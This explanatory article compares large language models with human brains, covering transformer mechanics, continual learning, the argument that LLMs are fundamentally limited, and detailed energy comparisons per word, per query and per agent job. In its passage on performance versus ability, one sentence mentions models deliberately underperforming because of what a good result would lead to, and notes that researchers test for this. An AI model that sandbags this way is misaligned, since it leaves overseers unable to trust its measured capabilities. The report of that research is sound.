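# Are large language models fundamentally limited compared with human cognition? Energy use, continual learning, understanding and reasoning

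## How language models and brains work, and what a fundamental limit would be

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then, usually, to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, people have compared these systems with human minds, and a number of critics, many of them neuroscientists, argue that LLMs are fundamentally limited. They point out that a brain runs on about 20 watts and keeps learning throughout life, while an LLM needs far more power and stops learning when its training ends. Some critics add that LLMs neither understand what they write nor reason flexibly. Defenders reply that the gaps are smaller than critics claim, that they come from current engineering, or that tests understate what the models can do.

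This dispute is partly about machines and brains, and partly about what "fundamental" means. This section starts with the machines because several of the claims about them depend on details of how they work.

### From text to tokens and back

Nearly all of today's LLMs are transformers, a network design that a Google team introduced in 2017 for machine translation. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, traces how transformers displaced earlier designs, which processed a sentence one word at a time and were hard to train. A transformer can process all the words of a passage in parallel.

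A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary of words, parts of words and letters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. The network then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that serves as the token's initial description. During training, tokens with similar meanings come to have vectors that point in similar directions.

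The vectors pass through a stack of layers, typically dozens of them. Each layer begins with an operation called attention, in which every position takes in information from earlier positions. In the phrase "river bank", the vector for "bank" starts out neutral between money and water, and attention shifts it towards water by mixing in information from "river". To set the proportions of the mixture, the layer computes from each vector three further vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The share that position i takes from position j is

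a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j) / √d) ÷ Σ exp(q(i)·k(m) / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over every position m up to i. The closer the match between a query and a key, the larger the share. The layer adds up the values v(j), each multiplied by its share, and combines the result with the vector already at position i. Each vector then goes through a small network of its own, which multiplies it by learned weights, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies again.

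After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A program picks one token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token. A page of output takes several hundred repetitions.

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so a hard token gets no more successive steps of computation than an easy one. The model gets more steps only by writing more tokens, which is why it does better on hard problems when it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Attention also takes more computation as a text grows. Each layer has to relate about 500,000 pairs of positions in a text of 1,000 tokens, and about 50 million in a text of 10,000. In IBM's *Why the human brain may hold the key to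 cheaper, smarter AI*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte calls attention a powerful way of relating elements to one another but notes that relating each to every other takes a lot of resources.

### Training, and what happens afterwards

The weights, the numbers by which the layers multiply their vectors, start out random. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the network receives passages of existing text and computes a probability for each possible next token. The training program then calculates the loss, −log P, where P is the probability the network assigned to the actual next token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with more text. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural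 networks and now a leading critic of LLMs, puts a typical training set at about 20 trillion tokens in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, a Chinese news report of an interview with him.

Such a simple target can produce rich internal structure. Popescu-Belis explains, in a sketch he admits is rough, that a network has to group words with similar uses to complete many different sentences correctly, and that its limited number of dimensions forces it to store those groups compactly.

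After pre-training alone, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) often responded to an instruction by rewording it. Around 2022, OpenAI's researchers built a second model that predicted how people would rate a response, and used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high predicted ratings. They also trained it on tens of thousands of pairs of instructions and answers written by people. Developers now follow pre-training with several stages of this kind. One is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, which has produced so-called reasoning models that write long chains of thought.

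After training, the company runs the finished model for its users, a stage called inference. In ordinary use, the weights no longer change. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the news site Transformer, gives the example of a user whose praise for a good answer has no effect on the model's weights.

The context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time, does change from one moment to the next. A chatbot appears to remember the start of a conversation because, as *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) describes, a system outside the model stores the whole exchange word for word and feeds it in again with every new prompt. Text in the window can change a model's behaviour a great deal. If a user lists twenty invented words with their meanings, the model can translate sentences that contain them without any change to its weights. Researchers call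 this in-context learning, and it lasts as long as the text stays in the window.

Whether in-context learning counts as learning depends on the definition. If learning means updating a model's weights, a deployed LLM learns nothing. But if a system learns whenever experience improves what it does next, an LLM learns during every long conversation and forgets afterwards. Critics who write that language models cannot learn after training are usually using the first definition, or a stricter version of the second that requires the improvement to last.

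### The brain in a few facts

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, though IO+'s *ai has a lot to learn from the brain* gives 80 billion. A neuron receives signals through junctions called synapses and, when its inputs are strong enough, sends out a brief electrical pulse, or spike. Estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) estimate that a neuron in the areas that serve learning, memory and decisions has about 10,000 potential inputs. If every neuron in the brain had that many, the total would be roughly 900 trillion, near the top of the range. The true figure is probably lower because the small, very numerous cells of the cerebellum have only a handful of inputs each.

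The human brain runs on about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. That power maintains its cells and supports sight, movement and breathing as well as thought, and it hardly varies with what the person is doing. Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, describe this steadiness as a striking and neglected feature of how brains use energy. The total is low partly because most neurons are silent most of the time. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, put the share active at any moment at about 0.1 per cent, whereas a standard transformer multiplies by billions of weights at every step. The brain also saves energy because synapses both store information and help compute with it, so data does not have to move between a memory and a processor.

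A brain's synapses keep changing as a person acts, with no separate training phase. These changes happen at several speeds. Chiel and colleagues describe short-term changes, over 10 to 100 milliseconds, that shape how a sequence of signals passes from cell to cell. They also describe long-term changes, over minutes to days, that alter how much a synapse counts in later computation. Weight updates in artificial networks roughly correspond to the long-term changes, but these networks mostly lack the fast ones. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired hardware, describes many learning mechanisms working together in the brain while using very few resources.

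Human learning is divided between brain regions, and part of it happens offline. According to Zador and colleagues, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records single episodes within one or a few exposures, while the neocortex, the folded outer sheet, changes slowly and extracts what many episodes have in common. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent activity and the neocortex gradually takes it up. Language models still differ greatly from this. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, an earlier and longer account of the same research workshop, Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) count only two timescales in an LLM, a long and expensive pre-training and a fast inference that leaves the weights unchanged.

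### The sceptical argument

From these facts critics draw a conclusion about what language models can ever be. Few of them set it out step by step, but the reasoning has this shape:

1. A human brain thinks on very little power and learns all the time.
2. A language model needs far more energy, and it stops learning when its training ends.
3. Low energy use and continual learning are essential to cognition, or else they are signs of something that is.
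4. Therefore language models are fundamentally limited compared with human cognition.

Zador and colleagues come closest to making the full case that current AI is fundamentally limited. Their paper grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 with about seventy researchers and programme managers. It identifies three gaps in current AI: an inability to act in the physical world, a lack of learning after deployment, and inefficient use of energy and data. Zador and colleagues call these gaps "architectural" and think scaling alone is unlikely to close them. They regard the usual remedies as workarounds. Retrieval, in which a program fetches documents and puts them into the context window, leaves the model's long-term knowledge unchanged. A longer window is still a fixed buffer that empties between sessions. Further training on new material has to happen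 offline and degrades what the model learned before, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

Others focus on a single step in the argument. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck to general intelligence and that nobody will remove it within the next few years. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him. On energy, *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a commentary by critics from linguistics, contrasts the brain's 20 watts with the enormous training that LLMs require, as part of its argument that human language works in a fundamentally different way. Powell makes a popular version of the energy argument in the newsletter post *Condensed energy and channeled brute force*, which attributes AI's recent successes in mathematics to massed energy rather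 than to intelligence as such.

LeCun reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, he called LLMs very limited and said they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). He thinks a system that learns to continue sequences of words does not acquire a model of the physical world. He proposes a different architecture, JEPA, which learns to predict how an abstract representation of its surroundings will change.

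The first two premises are broadly true, though both need qualifying. The argument rests mainly on the third, whose two halves need different support. If low power were essential to cognition, the same computation would count as cognition on an efficient chip but not on a wasteful one. Critics themselves give reason to doubt that low power is essential. Zador and colleagues trace much of the waste to hardware that separates memory from processing, and Fellous and colleagues blame the simulation of networks on digital computers. In principle, engineers could run the same weights on better hardware and get the same answers using less energy. Brains also had to evolve to be energy-efficient whether or not efficiency has anything to do with thought, since, as Chiel and colleagues note, an organism that chronically uses more energy than it takes in will not survive.

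High energy use might still be a sign that a system gets its results by storing and searching enormous amounts of material where a person would use a few general ideas. That suspicion is reasonable, but measuring energy use can't confirm it or rule it out. Testing it requires studying how the system solves problems and what happens when the problems are new.

Continual learning has a better claim to be essential. A being that could never retain anything new would lack much of what people mean by a mental life, and it could not do most jobs well for long. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, the most explicit recent defence of necessity, argues that consciousness requires continual learning and that deployed LLMs are therefore not conscious. The paper accepts that the models are intelligent. Its argument, if sound, would show that a model with frozen weights cannot have experiences,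 but not whether it can understand or reason.

### What "fundamental" can mean

Suppose all the same that the third premise is true. The conclusion still contains a word that the premises do not supply. They describe language models as people build them at present, and "fundamentally" makes a claim about what such models could become. At least three different claims travel under that word:

1. **A provable limit** holds for every system of the design, whatever its size and training.
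2. **A limit of the present design** holds for language models as companies now build and train them, and would disappear if someone amended the design or the training.
3. **A shortfall of scale** would disappear with more of the same: more data, more computation, a larger network.

Establishing a provable limit requires a proof and a check that real systems satisfy its assumptions. Such claims tend to fail at the check, and a single counterexample is enough to refute them. For example, a theorem might show that a network with a fixed number of layers cannot solve some class of problems in a single pass. It would apply to every transformer that has to answer in one pass, but not automatically to a model that writes out fifty intermediate steps and takes each as input to the next, and even less to a model that can run a program.

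The equations of a transformer contain no rule about when training must end, and companies stop it for practical reasons, so fixed weights are not a limit of this provable sort, though they are sometimes presented as one. Researchers are experimenting with weights that change after deployment. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on work by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues, who gave a model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, along with graded answers to practice problems in mathematics and a workspace with the usual training tools switched off. In the best session, the model's edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. The researchers attribute the separation of training from use to present tools and deny that intelligence requires it. The result is enough to counter the claim that a language model's weights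 cannot change in use, but it is thin evidence for a practical way of learning. Five of the eight reported sessions under that protocol ended with no edit submitted, each session started again from the original weights so that gains did not build up, smaller versions of the model failed, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

Establishing a limit of the present design requires a failure that persists as models grow and a feature of the design that explains it. The case is strong if changing that feature removes the failure. In a small historical example, training on more text had not taught OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow instructions and answer questions reliably, but a new kind of training did. For memory, Google researchers have proposed a change that resembles the division of labour between hippocampus and neocortex. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The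 Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes their "sleep framework", in which a model periodically stops taking input, moves what it picked up in use into newly opened weights, and rehearses on text it generates itself. The reported tests are promising, but Google has described a research method, not a product.

Testing whether a shortfall is due to scale requires a series of models that share a design and differ in size or data. Further scaling is a plausible remedy if scores climb steadily along the series, but not if they flatten well below the human level. Progress from year to year is weaker evidence because companies enlarge their models and change their training methods at the same time. Zador and colleagues concede that frontier models now handle paraphrased questions and odd formatting with a fluency that would have seemed impossible five years earlier. The earlier difficulty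 with these tasks was therefore not permanent, but the improvement alone does not show whether size or method removed it. Even a shortfall that scale would fix in principle can persist if there is not enough money or electricity to keep scaling. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that continued scaling of large general models is running into local power grid failures, heavy water use and diminishing returns on data, and they propose networks of small specialised models instead.

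Most of the scientific critics argue for a limit of the present design, even when their language suggests a stronger claim. Zador and colleagues propose a research programme whose near-term goals include memory systems that researchers could test as modules within existing frameworks. They expect scaling to keep producing gains, and they leave open whether the current approach will level off in three years or in fifteen. LeCun is harsher and wants to replace the design rather than repair it. The optimists also disagree with the critics more about timing and difficulty than about the kind of limit. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that continual learning may be less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas as predicting a satisfying solution in 2026.

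Some disagreements about the limits of language models are only about labels. If a transformer is modified to consolidate memories every night but still produces text one token at a time, a defender will call it a language model that has overcome its limits, while a critic who agrees about every fact can call it the new architecture that critics had asked for. Claims about limits are therefore more useful when they specify which feature is supposed to cause which failure than when they refer to language models in general.

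### Differences, deficits and test results

Transformers differ from brains in many ways, including having no spikes, no variety of synapses, and nothing like glia, the cells that feed and maintain neurons. Such differences prove little by themselves about whether transformers are limited, just as aircraft are not defective because their wings do not flap. Some writers who know these differences well do not treat them as faults. Quanta Magazine titled a 2025 article *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. Toyoizumi and colleagues want engineers to borrow from biology where it helps, but not imitate it for its own sake. Popescu-Belis finds LLMs a poor model of how people process language but allows that they may understand it "in their own ways".

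To show that a difference between language models and brains is a deficit, one must identify a worthwhile task that the difference prevents or hinders. Zador and colleagues describe a medical image classifier that performs worse after a move to a second hospital, with different scanners and patients, and cannot correct itself. The classifier is not a language model, but the example shows how the lack of a specific ability, learning after deployment, can hinder a useful task, reading scans in a new hospital.

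The same difference between brains and language models can favor either one, depending on the standard used. Nai Ding of Zhejiang University and his colleagues found that the brain does less next-word prediction at the boundaries of sentences and major phrases. Ding told IBM that at those points the brain is compressing the words just finished into a single higher-level unit. A transformer keeps every token in its window available, which takes more computation. The brain's method is more energy-efficient, but the transformer's has obvious advantages for someone who needs the exact wording of a clause forty pages back.

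Test results can be hard to interpret because a system's performance on one occasion may differ from its ability. Performance is how the system did under particular conditions, such as the wording of the question, the tools available and the time allowed. Ability is what it could do across a range of suitable conditions. The same distinction applies to people. Stanford's *Mind in the mirror*, a feature on Surya Ganguli, a scientist at the university, mentions a child who often uses words correctly but shrugs when he asks her what they mean. She would get no credit for those words on a vocabulary test that required definitions.

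GPT-3 also often failed to answer questions before its later training. Reinforcement learning and a modest number of examples, tiny compared with the pre-training text, were enough to turn the same kind of network into a useful assistant, which suggests that much of the knowledge was already in the weights. Researchers use the word "elicitation" for the prompting, tools and further training that bring out what a model can do. Refusals show even more clearly that a model can fail to do something it is able to do. Popescu-Belis points out that OpenAI's models could at first answer requests about explosives and later learned to decline them. A model may also deliberately underperform because of what a good result would lead to, and researchers have begun to test for this.

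The opposite error, crediting a model with an ability it lacks, is as common. A model can score well because its training data contained the answers, or close variants of them, and then fail on a problem that a person would consider the same. Better test design reduces both errors but doesn't eliminate them. Fellous and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a clear way to establish whether an agent, "artificial or natural", has learned a robust model of the world. In practice, a failure is good evidence that language models cannot do something if it persists after changes of wording, tools and further training. Success is good evidence of an ability when the training data could not have contained the problems.

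## Energy used in doing a task

The energy efficiency of language models and brains should be compared by dividing the energy each uses by the work it does, which gives joules per word, per answer or per finished job. The claim that language models use far more energy than brains usually rests instead on a comparison of power, the rate at which a system uses energy (one watt is one joule per second). Colossus 2, which the research organisation Epoch AI ranked in September 2026 as the largest AI data centre in operation, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, enough for 47 million brains at 20 watts each. But a data centre can serve a great many users, or train a new model, in the time a brain serves one person.

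A brain's power use hardly varies, so the energy it uses on a task is 20 watts multiplied by the time the task takes. A model that uses 1,200 joules on an answer therefore uses as much energy as a brain does in one minute. If a person would need more than a minute to give an equally good answer, the model uses less energy.

### Energy per word

In *More than MACs*, Wilkie Olin-Ammentorp of Argonne National Laboratory found that 12 language models used distinctly less energy per word than people do. He based the human figure on the speed of conversation. At the median rate of about 200 words a minute, a brain uses 6 joules per word. At 100 words a minute it uses 12 joules, and at 300 it uses 4. For the models, he used measurements from ML.Energy, a project that records how much electricity Nvidia's chips use when they run openly available models, and counted two tokens per word.

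Newer measurements from the same project support the same conclusion. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models that produce text, images or video. One was Qwen 3 32B, a language model with 32 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its lowest energy use in ordinary conversation on Nvidia's B200 chip was 0.151 joules per token. At two tokens per word, that is 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the brain's figure.

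This result covers only the chip, and Qwen 3 32B is a fairly small model. The advantage shrinks or disappears for the large commercial systems that most people use. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, gives a figure of 0.34 watt-hours (1,224 joules) for a short chat answer, including the rest of the server and the cooling. Such an answer has roughly 250 to 500 tokens, so it uses 5 to 10 joules per word, about the same as a brain.

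The estimate for Anthropic's models is higher still. *WFDB-x* (2026), an account of a software project that Claude Opus 5.5 agents carried out in October 2026, uses a factor of 1,950 watt-hours per million output tokens, or 7 joules per token and 14 per word. However, Anthropic publishes no energy figures, and a blogger inferred this factor partly from the company's prices. A small model on a busy chip clearly uses less energy per word than the brain, but nobody outside the companies can say whether the largest models do too.

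Measuring speech also favors the brain, because people talk much faster than they compose. Someone who writes finished prose at 20 words a minute uses 60 joules per word. But during conversation the brain also uses energy to follow the listener's face and keep the body upright. Olin-Ammentorp attributes all of this energy to the words, arguing that a brain cannot switch off its other functions.

Another weakness of measuring energy per word is that reasoning models write thousands of words the user does not need. When Chung and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B graduate-level science questions with reasoning switched on, it produced an average of 7,035 tokens per response, against 627 in conversation. Its energy per word was still about 0.6 joules, but its energy per response rose from 95 joules to 2,192. The chip alone therefore used as much energy per response as a brain uses in 110 seconds. A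 specialist would probably take longer than that to answer such a question, so the model may still use less energy, but by a much smaller margin than the energy per word suggests.

### Memory traffic and batching

Much of the energy in running a language model goes into moving numbers rather than multiplying them. The weights are stored in memory chips beside the processor, because the fast memory inside the processor holds only tens of megabytes. To produce a single token, the processor has to read all the weights of an ordinary model from these chips. A model with 10 billion weights of 8 bits each occupies 10 gigabytes, and Nvidia's H100 chip can read at most about 3.3 terabytes per second, so each token takes at least 3 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are mostly idle during that time, but at 300 watts the chip uses nearly 1 joule.

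Companies reduce this cost by batching, which means processing many users' requests together. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every request in the batch. With 100 requests, the share of that 1 joule falls to a hundredth of a joule each. Olin-Ammentorp describes the relationship with a simple formula, which can be rearranged as

energy per token ≈ m + k/b

where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to bring in the weights once, and m is the energy that each request needs however many others share the chip. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Part of the saving comes from static power, the electricity that a chip draws whether or not it is doing anything useful.

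A model that serves only one user loses these savings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with 3 billion weights, on one request at a time. It used 6.7 joules per token on an H100 and 4.1 on the newer H200, or about 13 and 8 joules per word. A model a tenth the size of Qwen 3 32B thus used more energy per word than a brain does. The test somewhat overstates the extra energy needed to serve one user, because the answers were short and the fixed energy of handling each request was spread over few tokens.

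Operators cannot enlarge batches indefinitely, because larger batches make users wait longer for each token and every request needs its own memory for the keys and values that attention computes from its context. Long chains of thought fill that memory quickly. On one B200 chip, Chung and colleagues could batch 512 conversations with Qwen 3 32B but only 128 reasoning tasks, which used twice as much energy per token. Adding chips sometimes saves energy because the extra memory allows larger batches. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, one H100 could handle only 64 requests at a time, while two could handle 2,048, which lowered the minimum energy per token by 68 per cent.

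A brain is efficient at processing one input at a time because its synapses store a lot of information where they use it. Olin-Ammentorp estimates their capacity at 59 to 590 terabytes, compared with 0.288 terabytes of memory in the largest of the 170 AI processors he examined. This advantage matters most for a robot, which has one stream of experience to process and can't spread the energy use across other users.

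Even so, the single-user penalty depends heavily on the hardware. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports on models running on a small device that drew around 30 watts, about 1.5 times as much as a brain. In one successful run, an agent wrote 102,000 tokens in 80 minutes. At 30 watts, that is about 1.4 joules per token, or 3 joules per word, for a single user. Mixture-of-experts models also save energy by activating only some of their weights for each token. Chung and colleagues found that a Qwen model of this kind used less than a third as much energy per token as an ordinary one of similar total size.

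The same model can use several times more energy per token to give the same answers, depending on the chip and how many people are using the model at once.

### Energy per query

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that the fair comparison is between the energy a person uses to answer a question and the energy a trained model uses to answer it. Measured that way, he said, AI has "probably" already caught up with people in energy efficiency (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*).

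In June 2025, Sam Altman put the energy use of an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, or 1,224 joules. A brain uses that much in 61 seconds. Altman did not explain how OpenAI calculated the figure or which parts of the system it covers, and it predates GPT-5.

Google has been more open. In a paper of August 2025, it reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much energy as the brain uses in 43 seconds. According to TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, the AI chips accounted for 58 per cent of this and the processors and memory around them for 24 per cent. Spare machines and data-centre overheads, such as cooling, made up the rest. Google's figure was 0.10 watt-hours when it counted only active chips. No independent body has verified the measurements. A minority of very long requests could also use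 much of the energy without affecting the median.

Outside estimates mostly agree with the two companies. Bahi compares five figures for the default models of ChatGPT and Gemini or for similar large services, all between 0.24 and 0.42 watt-hours. Three of the five are calculated from assumed hardware and usage, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, a 2026 article in *Joule*, gives one of these calculated figures, a median of 0.31 watt-hours. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives a higher figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, but he includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

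On these figures, Altman's claim is plausible for ordinary chat, because few people could draft a letter or summarise a report in a minute. The brain uses far less energy when it only has to recall a fact. Two seconds of recall take 40 joules, about a thirtieth of Altman's figure.

The claim is much less certain for reasoning models. Bahi estimates that a reasoning model uses 4.7 watt-hours per answer, enough to run a brain for 14 minutes, with a range from 1.1 to 34. Nine of the ten estimates behind this value come from a single modelling study. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) bases its calculations on one of the highest modelled figures, 33.8 watt-hours for GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. That would run a brain for an hour and 41 minutes. Measurements of open models are lower. Chung and colleagues tested several reasoning models on science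 questions and found a mean across models of 4,625 joules per response, or 1.3 watt-hours, for the chips alone. Multiplying by about 1.7 to cover the rest of the building gives 2.2 watt-hours, less than half Bahi's central value.

### Energy for a whole job

A brain uses 140 watt-hours in seven hours of work, roughly a working day. The natural comparison is with an agent, a model that runs in a loop with tools and may call itself dozens of times before it finishes.

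Researchers have directly measured the energy used by agents that they could run on their own machines. In *AgentStop* (2026), a coding agent based on the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B tried to fix bugs in real software. An attempt could take up to ten minutes and 60 calls to the model, and a failed one used 3.0 watt-hours on average, as much as the brain uses in nine minutes. The engineering tasks in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* took longer. Twelve attempts at power-system problems used between 42 and 102 watt-hours each, with a median of 79. For power electronics simulations, run with models including Flash-Next, the median ranged from 17 watt-hours for finding a defect to 98 for building a circuit with a large token budget. An engineer who solved one of the power-system problems in less than about four hours would typically have used less brain energy than the agent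 used.

Only estimates are available for the leading commercial agents. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from the end of May to late July 2026. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96 per cent of these were cache reads, in which the model reuses stored results for text it has already processed. Hausfather knew the exact token counts but had to assume how much energy each kind of token needs. He estimated 60 to 290 watt-hours per prompt, with a central estimate of 150. The range depends mainly on whether a cache read takes 1 or 25 per cent as much energy as new input. Sessions usually contained several prompts, and the median session used about 600 watt-hours.

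So Hausfather's average prompt used about as much energy as a brain does in a working day. Some prompts may well accomplish a day's work, while others only correct a mistake in the previous step. He also uses agents more heavily than most people. He cites another programmer, Simon Couch, whose median session took about 41 watt-hours, a fifteenth of Hausfather's. Digital Trends describes a study in which an agent running on a model with 70 billion weights used more energy per request, 348 watt-hours on average. The chips stood idle for up to 54.5 per cent of the time while they waited for outside tools, but still drew power.

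| Work | Model and date | Energy | Brain time at 20 watts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median text prompt | Gemini apps, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | Google's measurement |
| Average query | ChatGPT, June 2025 | 0.34 Wh | 61 seconds | Altman's statement, without a method |
| Graduate-level science question | Qwen 3 32B, January 2026 | 0.61 Wh | 110 seconds | Measured, chip only |
| Failed software repair | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, May 2026 | 3.0 Wh | 9 minutes | Measured on a local machine |
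| Attempt at a power-system problem | Locally run agents, 2026 | 42–102 Wh | 2 to 5 hours | Measured on a local machine |
| Average prompt to a coding agent | Claude Code, summer 2026 | 60–290 Wh | 3 to 14.5 hours | Counted tokens, estimated energy |

The premise that a language model needs far more energy than a brain is therefore false for ordinary chat. For work by agents it is sometimes true, depending on how long a competent person would need for the task. An agent that uses 150 watt-hours on a request is about five times as efficient as the brain if the request replaces a week's work, but the brain is 45 times as efficient if it replaces ten minutes' work.

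These ratios also assume that the two results are equally good. If an agent succeeds in one attempt out of three, and each attempt uses 79 watt-hours, each success takes 237 watt-hours on average. Someone must also check which attempt succeeded, and an hour of checking adds 20 watt-hours of brain energy. Failed attempts can use the most energy. In the power-electronics study, one run on a hard task used up its allowance of 230,000 tokens after 187 minutes, whereas a run that passed took 80 minutes.

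Using more agents does not reliably improve the result. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared several arrangements on software tasks. The version without agents used the least energy in 11 of 15 combinations of task and hardware, and the version with multiple agents used the least in none. However, the version with multiple agents was the most accurate on average on one task, detecting security vulnerabilities.

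### Operations per joule

Another way to compare energy use is to count elementary operations instead of completed work. The brain's neurons fire about 0.7 times a second on average. If each spike arriving at a synapse counts as one operation, the brain's 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses perform 70 to 700 trillion operations a second. At 20 watts, that is 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule.

Olin-Ammentorp compared this range with the 170 AI processors in his survey. Most fell below the lower end, though some that calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers came close to it or exceeded it. He thinks the gap could disappear within about a decade if past trends continue. According to Hausfather, Nvidia's B300, at its lowest precision, uses about a quarter as much energy per operation as the H100, which came out in 2022. A gain of that size would move a chip from just below the brain's range to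 well inside it.

The comparison depends on the assumption that one synaptic event equals one multiplication, which Olin-Ammentorp himself calls reductive. A weight multiplies its input in the same way every time, whereas a synapse releases its chemical signal only with a certain probability, and the effect depends on how active the synapse has been in the last fraction of a second. The branches of the receiving neuron then combine their inputs in non-linear ways before the signal reaches the cell body. Chiel and colleagues add that some signalling chemicals drift out of the synapse and affect neurons with no direct connection to it. They mention a proposed unit, the BioFlop, that would make biological and digital computation comparable, but its value is hard to determine because neurons do not work in discrete digital steps. If one synaptic event were equivalent to a hundred multiplications,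 the brain's range would rise to between 350 trillion and 3,500 trillion multiplications per joule, far beyond any chip in the survey.

Chiel and colleagues also cite an estimate that imitating a human brain on digital computers would take orders of magnitude more energy than the United States produces in a year. This estimate, which draws on a Swiss project to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail, shows how much energy it takes to simulate neurons. It is poor evidence about how much energy thinking takes by other means, because a brain imitating a computer also uses far more energy than the computer does. A person who spends five minutes multiplying two eight-digit numbers on paper uses 6,000 joules of brain energy, while a chip uses a few trillionths of a joule for the same multiplication.

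Efficiency per operation also leaves out how many operations a task takes. In the 0.3 seconds it takes to say a word, the brain's synapses handle between 21 and 210 trillion events. Qwen 3 32B performs about 64 billion weight multiplications to produce two tokens. Much of the brain's activity has nothing to do with the word, but the difference explains how a machine can use more energy than the brain per operation and still use less per word.

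### Where to draw the boundary

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, argue that efficiency comparisons are meaningful only if researchers specify which energy is included and what task is measured. In their extreme example, a device that receives blank memory from outside can, in theory, store information while giving off almost no heat. It appears almost perfectly efficient only because the calculation leaves out the energy used outside the device to blank the memory.

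An AI system's energy use can be measured for the chip alone or, at the widest reasonable boundary, for the whole building, including cooling. Google's breakdown implies that the full figure is about 1.7 times the chip's. Ostrovsky reports that chips receive less than half of the power in an AI data centre, which implies a factor above two. For a person, the narrowest boundary is the brain, which uses 20 watts, but the brain needs the heart and lungs to work, and the whole body uses about 100 watts. Widening both boundaries therefore makes the AI system compare better, because the human figure grows fivefold and the AI system's only about twofold.

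In some cases, the choice of what to count doesn't change which is more efficient. Qwen 3 32B in conversation is about 12 times as efficient per word as a person if one compares the building's energy use with the brain's, and about 100 times as efficient if one compares the chip's with the whole body's. With agents, the choice can reverse the result. If a Claude Code prompt uses 150 watt-hours and replaces three hours of work, the person is more efficient when one counts only the brain, which would have used 60 watt-hours, but the agent is more efficient when one counts the whole body, which would have used 300.

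The human total could also include the equipment that the person works with. Hausfather estimates that his laptop draws about 50 watts, so over seven hours it uses 350 watt-hours, two and a half times as much as his brain. Altman includes twenty years of food and the whole of human evolution, but these are part of the energy used in learning, as is the energy used to train the models.

Which energy use to count depends on the question. For a claim about cognition, the closest match is between the brain and the chips with their memory, because neither digestion nor cooling a building is part of thinking. Claims about electricity supply should count the whole data centre, and the brain hardly matters to them. A person's brain keeps using 20 watts while a model does a task for them, so the model's energy use is additional.

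## Energy, computation and data used in learning

A brain that runs on 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a person's first 20 years, during which they learn to walk and talk, go to school and perhaps start a profession. Training a large language model takes far more energy. The difference depends on the model and on whether one counts only the final training run or also the experiments that led up to it.

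### Energy used in training

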